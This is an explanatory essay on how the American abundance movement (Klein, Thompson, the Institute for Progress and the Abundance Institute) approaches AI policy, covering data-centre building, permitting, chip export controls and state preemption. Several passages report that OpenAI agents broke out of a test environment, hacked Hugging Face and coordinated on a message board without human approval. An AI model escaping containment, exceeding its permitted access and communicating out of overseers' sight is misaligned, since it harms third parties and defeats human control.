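# The abundance movement on AI policy: building, growth and safety

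## What the abundance movement is, and what Klein and Thompson say about AI

The abundance movement is a loose group of American writers, researchers and campaigners who think the United States has made it too hard to build and to invent. Their shared programme, the abundance agenda, aims to increase the supply of housing, energy, infrastructure and new technology by removing what blocks it. The movement has no single leader, and its members range from liberals to libertarians. Two liberals wrote its best-known text: Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host at the New York Times, and Derek Thompson, who writes a newsletter and hosts the podcast Plain English. Artificial intelligence is an awkward subject for everyone in the movement because it needs data centres, power lines and chips, the kind of thing they want the country to build faster, but many of the people who make it say it could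 be very dangerous.

Klein and Thompson (2025) argue in *Abundance* that to have a better future, the United States must build and invent more of what it needs. They call its shortages "chosen scarcities". In their account, builders put up homes and infrastructure quickly after the Second World War but polluted the air and water, and the environmental laws passed in response now delay the clean energy projects that the climate requires. They similarly argue that funding rules and regulation pull scientists away from their most promising work. Their figures are better evidence that shortages exist than of what caused them. The United States started and finished only three new nuclear reactors between 1973 and 2024. It has about 425 dwellings per thousand people, while France and Italy have nearly 600. The median home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and 6 times in 2020.

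A public toilet in San Francisco shows the cause more clearly. Klein described it to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025). The estimate was $1.7 million, even though the park already had a water connection. When Klein looked into why, he found seven to nine agencies, several public comment periods and many procurement rules. Nobody had asked for all this. Klein calls it drift, and distinguishes it from cases where neighbours oppose an apartment block and use the rules to stop it. Drift is easier to fix, since few people would defend it.

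Klein and Thompson judge a public problem by asking whether more supply would solve it. They argue that Democrats have tended to give people money for things such as rent, health insurance and college fees. If the supply of homes cannot grow, a housing voucher mostly raises rents. They are content for some goods, such as virtual-reality headsets, to stay expensive, because they don't consider access to them a matter of justice. They write that government must fund risky technologies whose payoff is social, because markets will not, and that it has to become capable of doing so.

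### Two think tanks

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched in 2022. It calls itself non-partisan and works with officials of both parties on issues such as skilled immigration, science funding and biosecurity. On AI, it is best known for proposing Special Compute Zones, where the government would speed up the building of very large data centres in return for strong security. Its funders include the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also among the largest funders of research on AI risk. This may help explain why IFP's AI work includes safety, though the funding is weak evidence of IFP's motives.

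The Abundance Institute, based in Utah, is further to the right. Its chief executive, Christopher Koopman, launched it in 2024, before Klein and Thompson's book came out, and its use of the word "abundance" does not mean it shares their programme. The Institute favours free markets and campaigns for light regulation of new technology. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, leads its work on AI. Koopman previously ran the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, which the Charles Koch Foundation helped to fund, but that does not show who funds the Institute, and American charities need not publish their donors' names.

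### AI in the book

None of the five chapters of *Abundance* (Grow, Build, Govern, Invent and Deploy) is about AI. The twenty-page introduction contains one paragraph on AI and two brief mentions of it.

*Abundance* opens with an imagined morning in 2050, with cheap clean power, desalinated water and medicines that arrive by drone. Klein and Thompson write that "artificial intelligence, labor rights, and economic reforms" have together reduced poverty and shortened the working week. Most people finish in a few days what once took a full week, and their pay has not fallen. They explain that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, and so "its profits are shared". In this passage, they do not name a tax, dividend or form of ownership that would distribute those profits.

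The other two mentions of AI are shorter still. The first is in a list of technologies that the leftist writer Aaron Bastani puts at the centre of a post-work future. Klein and Thompson add that, without just policies and institutions, such technologies could speed up "inequality and despair". Later they include AI that adapts to children who learn differently among the things still to be invented.

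The introduction contains no argument about how to regulate AI. Campaigners who cite the abundance agenda against AI laws are extending an argument about housing and energy to a new subject, and that extension needs its own defence. The supply test also covers only some AI problems. It applies to a shortage of electricity for data centres, but not to an AI system that escapes its test environment, where making more of something would not obviously help.

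### Klein since the book

Klein gave his fullest early statement on AI policy in the conversation with Cowen, recorded in March 2025. Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Cowen himself suggested laying people off, if not first, then early on. At the time, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was cutting the federal workforce.

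Klein disagreed about the order, telling Conversations with Tyler that government should first decide what it wants AI to do and then look for the places where the results will pile up. This approach applies the book's method, a search for the next bottleneck, to AI. In drug development, if AI systems design many more molecules that are likely to work, the delay moves to testing, which needs laboratory animals, human volunteers and officials to review the results. Those parts of the system must grow, while others may shrink. In energy, AI could find better materials for solar panels, and the ability to issue permits would then matter more.

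Cowen reasonably replied that growing agencies can take staff from shrinking ones. He added that the image-generation company Midjourney had eight people at the peak of its innovation, so parts of government could surely run with far fewer people than they have now. Klein agreed in theory and called the civil service rules archaic, but he wanted to see the technology working before anyone fired people because of it.

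By December 2025, when he appeared on The Last Invention, a podcast about AI, Klein was talking more about what AI might take away; the transcript is StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025). Klein said that he takes the risk of human extinction seriously, but that focusing on it is not the most effective way to deal with it. Part of his reasoning was political. People use chatbots for homework and personal advice, and the more familiar the tool becomes, the less they believe it could kill everyone. He also doubted that an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power overnight, because there is "way too much friction in the world". He thought it extremely possible that people would hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until after some decades large parts of society ran on systems that nobody understood or controlled.

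Klein (2026), in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, sides with the economists who doubt that mass unemployment is coming. Unemployment stood at 4.3% in March 2026, and the number of accountants quadrupled in the forty years after the first electronic spreadsheet. He fears a moderate loss of jobs instead. He argues that Congress would have to act, as it did in the pandemic, if AI displaced 80 million workers, but that the country might blame the workers and move on if the number were 8 million. He points to competition from China, which by the best estimates eliminated around 2 million American jobs and devastated particular towns, whose residents got very little help. The pandemic and competition from China are only two precedents, but his point about politics is plausible.

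On 31 May 2026 Klein, in *We Must Shape AI's Future for Society, Not Just Prevent Its Harms*, called the dangers of AI "real, or at least plausible" and policies against them essential. He then complained that the debate had stopped there, with little said about what AI could do for the public. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026) lists the column's proposals:

- a publicly controlled model close to the best commercial ones;
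- subsidised computing power for universities and public agencies;
- guaranteed government purchases of AI solutions to public problems, on the pattern of Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme for Covid vaccines;
- AI help for citizens who deal with government services;
- new public datasets, like the protein database that made AI's success in predicting protein structures possible.

This is the closest either author's writing on AI comes to an abundance programme. It relies mostly on public money and public ownership, and very little on deregulation.

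Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own) coordinated to break out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Klein discussed this in August with Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. In *Fragments*, the programmer Martin Fowler (2026) quotes the part that struck him most. The agents had posted enormous numbers of messages to one another on a board they had set up inside the company's systems, and Klein observed that they never asked a human whether this was wanted.

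In October Klein asked New York Times readers whether they would press a button that made them richer than ever, with new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery, if it also meant that AI raced beyond human understanding and control. Mark Fondacaro's *Would I Press the AI Button?* (2026) describes Klein's answer as "a troubled maybe-not". Klein gave the example of his father, a mathematician, who had seen OpenAI's systems solve the central problems of his field in an afternoon. Klein concluded that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". The benefits he describes are close to those in the book's picture of a morning in 2050. He still wants them, but he no longer assumes that they justify what people would lose.

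### Thompson since the book

Thompson has written about AI mainly as a question of speed. In *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, Thompson (2026) says that East Coast journalists suspected him of boosterism, while builders in San Francisco criticized him for suggesting that AI might be a financial bubble. He thinks people confuse four separate disputes, over whether AI is useful, whether it thinks, whether it is a bubble, and whether it is good. On jobs, he says history is the strongest reason to expect little or slow displacement. The telephone was patented in 1876 but did not reach half of American households until the 1940s. His guest, the journalist Josh Tyrangiel, answered that AI can help to install itself, which electricity never could, and that investors are pressing chief executives to cut staff before the systems are ready.

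By April, Thompson had changed his mind about the bubble. In *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* (2026), he wrote that customers wanted more AI than the companies could supply, and that the scarce resource was now compute, the computing power that trains and runs the models. He stopped comparing AI to the railways, whose builders repeatedly crashed the economy, and compared it instead to early electricity, whose builders could not keep up with demand. If that is right, AI has become a supply problem of the kind the book describes. Another change he noticed in the same weeks was that Anthropic had held back its model Claude Mythos from general release because of its skill at hacking. Elezea's *The Great AI Cost Panic of 2026* (2026) reports that when companies then began to complain about the cost of AI agents, Thompson saw a normal adoption curve, in which firms spend too little, then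 too much, then cut back too far.

Much of his thinking depends on the idea of AI as a "normal" technology, which comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, not as a separate species or a superintelligence. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) ranks the essay among the best and wisest things written about AI, then asks, "But what if it's wrong?" The alternative is recursive self-improvement, where each model builds a better one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of reaching that threshold by 2028 at 60%. Thompson argues that the most urgent disputes over AI policy depend on which of these two views people believe.

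After the Hugging Face hack, Thompson (2026) returned to the subject with more urgency. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, he calls the agents' behaviour troubling and sets out to explain why people at the laboratories are building something they think could destroy the world, and what to do about it. He also asks whether their fears are justified or rest on misconceptions about AI and China.

Klein and Thompson have similar views on jobs, and both cite the spreadsheet as a precedent. They disagree about what would make AI alarming. For Thompson, much depends on whether AI turns out to be normal. Klein, who interviewed Narayanan in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), worries that ordinary, useful AI is enough for people to gradually give up control, which could happen even if Narayanan is right. Klein therefore has a reason to act that doesn't depend on a forecast, although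 "keep humans in charge" is harder to turn into law than a limit on a particular dangerous capability.

### The objection about power

Critics on the Democratic left, many of them from the anti-monopoly movement, say the book blames procedure for shortages and overlooks the companies that profit from them. They also doubt that more output will reach ordinary people unless someone makes sure it does.

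Klein and Thompson want both redistribution and greater supply. They support the main programmes that give people money for food, rent and health care, and write: "Redistribution is important. But it is not enough." Klein's favourite example is the Covid vaccine, which government helped to develop and supply faster, then gave to everyone free. This answers the criticism that they do not care who benefits, but it is a weaker answer to the criticism about power, because a firm that controls a scarce good may have the influence to prevent such a bargain.

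When Tyler Cowen asked Klein on Conversations with Tyler which argument against the abundance agenda troubled him most, Klein said the agenda "does not know what to do about the question of voice". The hearings and lawsuits that slow a project also give the people it would harm a way to object. Klein said the people who use these procedures are unrepresentative, because a block's current residents turn up while the future tenants of unbuilt apartments cannot. But he also said that a government that removes the procedures can become abusive, and he cited the political scientist Steven Teles, who calls what DOGE was doing "dark abundance".

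The objection has more force with AI because a few companies own the leading models. Fondacaro faults Klein for never examining the markets AI enters, and argues that people keep control of technology through institutions such as licensing and liability, whether or not anyone understands it. That is a fair answer to Klein's claim that control requires understanding. The suggestion that Klein ignores economic pressure is less fair, since by Fondacaro's own account Klein thinks that firms and governments which refuse to hand over control will lose to those that hand it over. Klein has also written that the wealth from AI may be hoarded. His proposals for a public model and subsidised computing power would spread access to the technology, but would not by themselves deliver the shared profits promised in the 2050 passage.

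## Building data centres and deciding who gets the chips

Klein's proposals for a public model and subsidised computing power depend on somebody building the data centres. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has the movement's most detailed plan for doing so. *Compute in America*, a series of papers it began in June 2024, sets three goals: build AI data centres in the United States, power them with next-generation energy, and develop the security technology to protect what companies make inside them.

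### Why power is slow to arrive

In the last paper in the series, written for the Institute for Progress in early 2025, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta call new sources of round-the-clock power the greatest bottleneck. The power has to be constant because the hardware is too expensive to leave idle when the wind drops. A data centre using Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Electricity adds only about 5% to that, roughly $560 a year.

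The United States has plenty of energy, but too few plants and power lines to deliver it soon. Fist and Datta blame permitting, equipment shortages and a lack of financing. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and annual construction has fallen from 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Banks avoid lending for types of reactor and geothermal plant that nobody has yet run at scale. NuScale was the first company to win US approval for a small modular reactor design, but its deal with a group of Utah utilities collapsed after interest rates and material prices pushed the proposed price from $59 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Fixing only permitting would therefore leave much of the delay in place.

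The evidence on permits is mixed. The office of Rep. Scott Peters, in *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress*, says that litigation delays projects by nearly four years on average, but that figure does not measure how many projects end up in court. Environmental groups reject the idea that federal environmental reviews are the main cause of delay, according to *House passes SPEED Act*, a Latitude Media article about an earlier permitting bill. In February 2026 the Institute for Progress, in *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty*, pointed to politicians as another cause. A developer can pass every review and still lose the project after an election. President Biden withdrew most offshore areas from oil and gas leasing in January 2025. President Trump cancelled the offshore wind areas the same month, and that December his administration suspended existing leases to stop wind projects.

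### The Special Compute Zone

IFP proposed Special Compute Zones for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest clusters at the time. Companies can train models wherever there is power, so the zones could go on federal land, beside nuclear plants, at retiring coal plants or at sites suited to geothermal power.

The plan has five parts, all of which a president could begin without Congress:

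- appoint an official to coordinate the buildout across agencies;
- survey federal land and other assets for suitable sites;
- use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to speed up permits and equipment;
- exempt some federal financing from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the law that makes agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it;
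- start a programme to secure AI data centres against foreign governments.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president could order manufacturers to supply turbines and transformers to data centres before their other customers. The order wouldn't increase the supply of this equipment, so a town utility that needed it would wait longer. The Act also allows federal lending to expand production, which fits the abundance agenda better.

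The legal shortcuts are the most aggressive part of the plan. Agencies could replace the normal environmental review with emergency arrangements, and the Secretary of Defense could exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act. Agencies could also keep reviews of classified projects secret, which IFP openly says would limit opponents' ability to sue. Klein's worry that the abundance agenda has no good answer on "voice" applies here. The national-security case is plausible for the models inside a data centre but much weaker for the gas plant next to it.

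In return for all this, the companies would have to meet security standards. IFP argues that the market produces too little security. Training a powerful model is very expensive, but a thief can run a stolen copy fairly cheaply, and the public would bear much of the harm. The companies are also racing each other, so one that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind. Government can change this because it controls faster access to electricity, which they all want. If every company must meet the same standard to get it, none falls behind by spending on security. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, sets a precedent. Companies that take the money must limit their expansion in China, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the money if they break the terms.

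The logic is sound, but it works only while the zone offers something that companies can't easily get elsewhere. They can also build on private land or in the Gulf states, which IFP says were trying to attract them with cheap energy and state money.

The security measures would cover supply chains, staff, hardware and networks. Government would help design the sites, attack them to find weaknesses, and vet employees. IFP's later proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, takes its name from the top of a five-step scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. A developer at that level could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers. RAND judged that no company could reach it at the time without help from the national security agencies. Reaching it would mean, for example, keeping a model's weights (the numbers produced by training,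 which are all a thief needs to copy the model) on an isolated network that very few people can access. Isolation might also help contain a model that tries to get out, as OpenAI's agents did this summer, but IFP's bargain is mainly meant to prevent theft.

### One cluster, worked through

A cluster that draws a constant 5 gigawatts uses about 44 terawatt-hours a year. The United States uses a little over 4,000, so one such cluster would add about 1% to national demand, as much as roughly 4 million households use. IFP eventually wants zones totalling tens to hundreds of gigawatts, and a constant 100 gigawatts would require about a fifth as much electricity as the country now uses.

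Suppose a company builds its cluster on federal land and starts with gas turbines on the site. Using federal land brings the project under NEPA, which usually does not apply to a data centre on private land without federal money or permits. The slowest NEPA reviews end in an environmental impact statement. Chilson and Smith (2025), in their *Comment on Request for Information* for the Abundance Institute, report that the statements finished in 2024 took a median of about 2.2 years and an average of 3.8. A categorical exclusion, an advance decision that a type of project needs no detailed study, could remove most of that time. The Defense Secretary's exemption would remove the endangered-species review, and generating power on the site would avoid the ten-year wait for a transmission line.

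None of this increases the supply of turbines. A gas plant takes as little as three years to build, but a company that ordered a turbine from GE Vernova in 2025 might have waited until after 2030 to get it. Cutting a four-year review to a few months might not have helped that company open its plant any sooner, unless the government also used its power to reorder the queue. The plant would also still need state air and water permits.

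Geothermal power would avoid the shortage of gas turbines. IFP calculates that 5 gigawatts would take 1,500 wells, far fewer than the oil industry drilled in each major shale region over five years, so drilling capacity is unlikely to be the limit. When IFP wrote, it was much less certain that the technology would work at that scale, because the pilot plant it cites produced 3.5 megawatts, less than a thousandth of what one cluster needs.

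### The Abundance Institute's alternative

The Abundance Institute also wants power to come online faster, but with less government involvement. In their March 2025 comment to the White House, Chilson and Smith propose a goal of connecting new power plants and large new users to the grid within one year. They want the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees most American grids, to rewrite its rules to meet that goal. They also want agencies to open more federal land to mining and energy projects of every kind.

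Chilson and Smith's model is Texas, which runs its own grid outside FERC's oversight. Texas added 25 gigawatts of generation from 2021 to 2023, while PJM, the large eastern grid that came second, added 15. Texas connects new plants quickly and orders them to cut their output when the lines are overloaded, while other grids first require long studies and often expensive upgrades. The comparison suggests that Texas's rules help, but the state also has cheap land and a lot of wind and sun, and Chilson and Smith do not separate these from the effect of the rules. Their approach would need far less public money than IFP's.

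The two groups would also attach different conditions to federal help. Chilson and Smith want agencies to give priority to projects in states with "AI-friendly" regulation, so a company with poor security could qualify if its state had few AI laws. IFP would give priority to companies that protect their models from theft, including those in heavily regulated states.

### What government has adopted

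Biden issued an executive order in January 2025 that opened federal land to AI data centres and set some security requirements. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thought those requirements were too weak, and objected that the order required clean power only and lacked a full plan for permits. Trump replaced it that July with an order that offered federal land, new exclusions from NEPA and support for gas. IFP had wanted companies to accept stronger security requirements in exchange for help building faster, but under Trump's order they got much of that help and owed little in return. In June 2026 IFP was still proposing such an exchange, this time through FERC, in "A Speed-for-Security Bargain for AI Data Centers".

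Congress has since gone further on permits. Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September 2026. In an explainer on 12 October, IFP called it the most comprehensive permitting bill yet. The Senate passed it on 19 November, CBS News reported in *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* (2026). Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026).

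The law covers energy and infrastructure in general, not only AI. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a supporter's summary of the bill as introduced, describes how it works:

- **Reviews:** federal agencies get enforceable deadlines under NEPA, and reviews under the water, wildlife and historic preservation laws get a defined scope.
- **Lawsuits:** the bill limits court challenges in line with the Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* decision, which told judges to defer to agencies on how much a review must cover.
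- **Politics:** a permit, once granted, is meant to survive a change of government.
- **Power lines:** regions must plan transmission together, and the federal government's power to approve a line when states do not is updated.

These provisions address most of the permitting problems IFP identified, but not the shortage of turbines or the reluctance of banks. The law is only days old, so there are no results yet.

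Supporters and opponents of the permitting reform law do not divide neatly by party. CBS News, in *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026), reports that unions and the clean energy industry were on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other. *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reports that many of the environmental groups warned of disaster. Roberts (2026), in *What’s up with the new federal permitting reform bill?*, says the bill's changes leave NEPA "toothless" and that its guarantees for permits have lawyers worried about "forever permits". That worry is hard to separate from the law's main attraction, because the guarantee that protects a wind farm from Trump would also protect a gas plant from his successor.

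The law may make IFP's own bargain harder to strike. If every project gets deadlines and some protection from lawsuits, the government has less to offer an AI company in exchange for expensive security.

### Keeping chips from China

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to have more chips and China to have fewer. In a March 2025 comment to the White House, it asked for faster data centre construction, support for open-source AI, better export controls and more capacity to enforce them.

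Later that year, while the Trump administration was deciding which chips Nvidia could sell to China, IFP published studies of two chip generations, Blackwell and the older Hopper. IFP estimated the total computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers would make in 2026, then divided it between the United States and China under different export policies. In the Hopper study, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get roughly 20 to 50 times as much of the new computing power as China. Unlimited sales of the H200, the best Hopper chip, would cut that advantage to between near parity and seven times. The ranges are wide because nobody knew how many chips China would buy, and because a chip's speed depends on how precisely it calculates. The study also counts only one year's production and leaves out the chips each country already has, so the total would shift more slowly than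 these ratios suggest. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

The Institute for Progress argues in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (19 October 2026) that the government could use its existing powers to double the current lead by the end of 2027. There is no single measure of that lead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that it is six to nine months, and that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China.

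Doubling the lead is a demanding target. IFP's deadline was a little over fourteen months away when the report appeared. For a six-month lead to become twelve, Chinese laboratories could make only about eight months' worth of American progress in that time. For a nine-month lead to become eighteen, they could make only about five. Assuming they now progress as fast as American laboratories, their relative pace would have to fall by nearly half in the first case and by almost two-thirds in the second.

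The newest US rule is one way to attempt this. Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting time on them in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Commerce Department has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to these rented chips. This is second-hand evidence about one company, but it suggests that renting had been a large gap in the controls and that closing it could matter a good deal.

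Critics doubt that controls will hold China back for long. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese laboratories' limited access to computing power to a lack of capital as well as to controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the American lead would therefore survive without controls. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that Chinese developers have turned to other kinds of progress, partly because of the limits they face. IFP's case requires only that controls slow China, but a lead on the most capable models would be worth less if China gained more from using cheaper ones widely.

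CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argues more broadly that blocking sales "might buy time" but is not a strategy. It recommends keeping foreign talent and investing in education and research. This is a good argument against relying on controls alone, but IFP does not do that. Its 2025 comment also asked for measures to attract AI researchers.

Nvidia and other supporters of sales argue that Chinese companies that buy American chips stay dependent on American technology, while a ban sends their business to domestic rivals such as Huawei. They are partly right, because a guaranteed market helps a rival improve. But China has been funding its own chip industry for more than a decade and is unlikely to stop just because Nvidia's chips are available. Dependence is also useful to Washington only if it is willing to cut off the supply, which the sellers oppose,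 and in the meantime Chinese companies would be using the chips to train their models.

### Who pays, and for how much growth

The buildout could cost the public money, for example through federal loans. IFP thinks government should take on some of the risk that keeps investors away from new kinds of power plant, so taxpayers would lose money if the projects failed. Even gas plants are risky. IFP notes that they take around 20 years to pay for themselves, while AI chips last about four, and a company replacing its chips may move somewhere with cheaper power.

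The other is through electricity bills. Power is such a small part of an AI company's costs that the company can outbid almost anyone for it. The new permitting law partly addresses this, since the bill Roberts describes makes data centres pay more than their share of grid costs. But paying for power lines would not stop them from driving up the price of gas and turbines for everyone else.

IFP replies that the country gets a great deal in return, because American companies will capture the "immense value" of leading in AI. So far the gain to the economy is small. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money spent on American data centres goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of higher productivity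 "debatable and not large".

In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, 0.3% is about $90 billion. Brookings puts the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. The 0.3% estimate weakens the argument for the buildout as a construction boom. It counts less against IFP, whose case rests mainly on security and on what the finished data centres will produce. But those gains are still a forecast, and the public is already bearing some of the costs.

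## Deciding which AI rules to write, and who should write them

Klein and Thompson have said little about which AI laws they would pass. IFP favours a federal transparency law. The Abundance Institute mostly wants to prevent new rules, and it has said more than the others about which rules it opposes and why.

### Permissionless innovation

The Institute starts from permissionless innovation, the principle that people may build and use a new technology without prior approval, and that the law should punish specific harms afterwards. In their March 2025 comment to the White House, Chilson and Smith ask for a single national regime that is "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led". They describe AI models as general-purpose software that poses no inherent risk to consumers until somebody puts it to use, so they want regulators to focus on uses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA),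 for example, would check an AI medical device but would have no authority over the company that trained the underlying model.

They expect existing law to deal with most other harms, and they want it to target whoever deployed the AI. A developer can't foresee every use of its model, they argue, and would respond to lawsuits by restricting what the model can do. They cite New York's deepfake law, which punishes people who make and spread harmful fakes but not the developers of image generators.

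This works well for deepfakes but badly when a developer loses control of its own model, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to KQED, one of the models involved was unreleased and more capable than any OpenAI was selling. OpenAI was running the models itself, so there was no separate deployer to blame. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, but the main federal hacking law punishes intentional break-ins, and apparently nobody intended this one.

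Chilson and Smith would also make every new federal AI rule pass a cost-benefit test. One of its questions is whether the rule reduces "empirical and significant risks". That is much easier to show for a harm that has already happened many times than for one that has never happened, however large it might be.

The Institute thinks fear explains much of the demand for regulation. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, use the word "technopanic" for intense public, political and academic reactions to a new technology. They concede that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly. They object to rhetoric meant to terrify people into extreme measures, and cite real examples, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that governments be willing to bomb rogue data centres. But alarming quotations can't show whether the alarm is justified.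 The paper also lists calls for sweeping regulation among the signs of panic, so anyone who wants strong rules will seem to show signs of panic.

Free-market writers now accuse parts of the abundance movement of techno-panic. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) says calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence were inevitable because so many people across the political spectrum dislike risk and disruption.

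### What the evidence can show

Supporters of light regulation often cite the internet. An article in the Washington Examiner makes the usual argument that no lawmaker thirty years ago foresaw online shopping on today's scale, and that strict safety rules would have been disastrous. The history shows that a huge industry can grow under light rules, though not that the rules caused the growth. Internet companies could also rely on a new law, Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 and which shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

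Chilson's newsletter, Out of Control, also draws on drug regulation. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might release advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replied that the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after Europe did, then took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. It cites estimates that delays in approving beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while AI models are often released and superseded within 10 to 15 months.

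This is good evidence that caution can kill people, and that officials have too little reason to count those deaths. The article does not weigh those deaths against the harm the FDA prevented, most famously by keeping thalidomide off the American market. The comparison also applies only to laws that require approval before release, and California's SB 53, the best-known state law, has no such requirement.

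The Institute argues that big companies can afford compliance lawyers and startups cannot. This is plausible, but neither the 2025 comment nor the newsletter's articles on SB 53 and the FDA estimate the cost of complying with an AI law.

Counts of bills are the weakest evidence. Chilson and Smith reported that states were considering more than 700 AI bills at the end of February 2025, and expected more than 1,000 to be introduced by the end of the legislative sessions. Most bills never become law, and many of these would have regulated very little. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, sorted through them in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* and found only several dozen that were "substantively regulatory", though he still considered that a lot.

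### The campaign to override state laws

The Institute's first big campaign is for preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. Republican leaders tried again late that year to pass preemption, through the annual defence bill, and failed.

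In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. Chilson and Smith had proposed similar tactics in March. They wanted agencies to say when a state's AI laws would cost it federal funds, and the government to back lawsuits arguing that such laws burden interstate trade. But an executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the campaign still needed Congress to pass a law.

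On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework for a federal AI law. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) quotes Chilson praising it as a continuation of Trump's policy of removing barriers. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026), Chilson answers critics who found the framework empty. He compares it to a term sheet, the short outline of what each side wants in a business deal, and says that each of its seven sections takes a position on a current dispute in Congress. Only one section is about preemption, while others cover child safety, fraud, intellectual property and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers over data centres and control of their own use of AI.

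Chilson makes two arguments for preemption that are hard to reconcile. He says no company can build products that comply with fifty different regimes at once, but also that the strictest state's rules could become the national standard. If they did, companies would in practice have one set of rules to follow, and the objection would be that California had written them. That objection is reasonable, since voters in other states did not elect California's legislature.

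He also denies that preemption would give AI companies immunity. Section 230 limited liability under existing law, whereas the framework would stop states from creating new duties and leave general tort law alone. That difference is real, but the Institute had earlier suggested something closer to Section 230. Chilson and Smith's options for Congress included a "negative liability law" to limit developers' liability when other people cause damage with their models.

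In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes parts of the White House plan but would not support it. He objects that the plan would strike down the state rules that matter most and put "essentially nothing" in their place, because it mentions catastrophic risks only in the context of national security. The laws Chilson says states would keep don't fill this gap, since neither zoning nor general law requires a developer to plan for a catastrophe.

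Congress then moved towards regulating frontier models. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. The pair's FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven bills approved in committee had reached the House floor.

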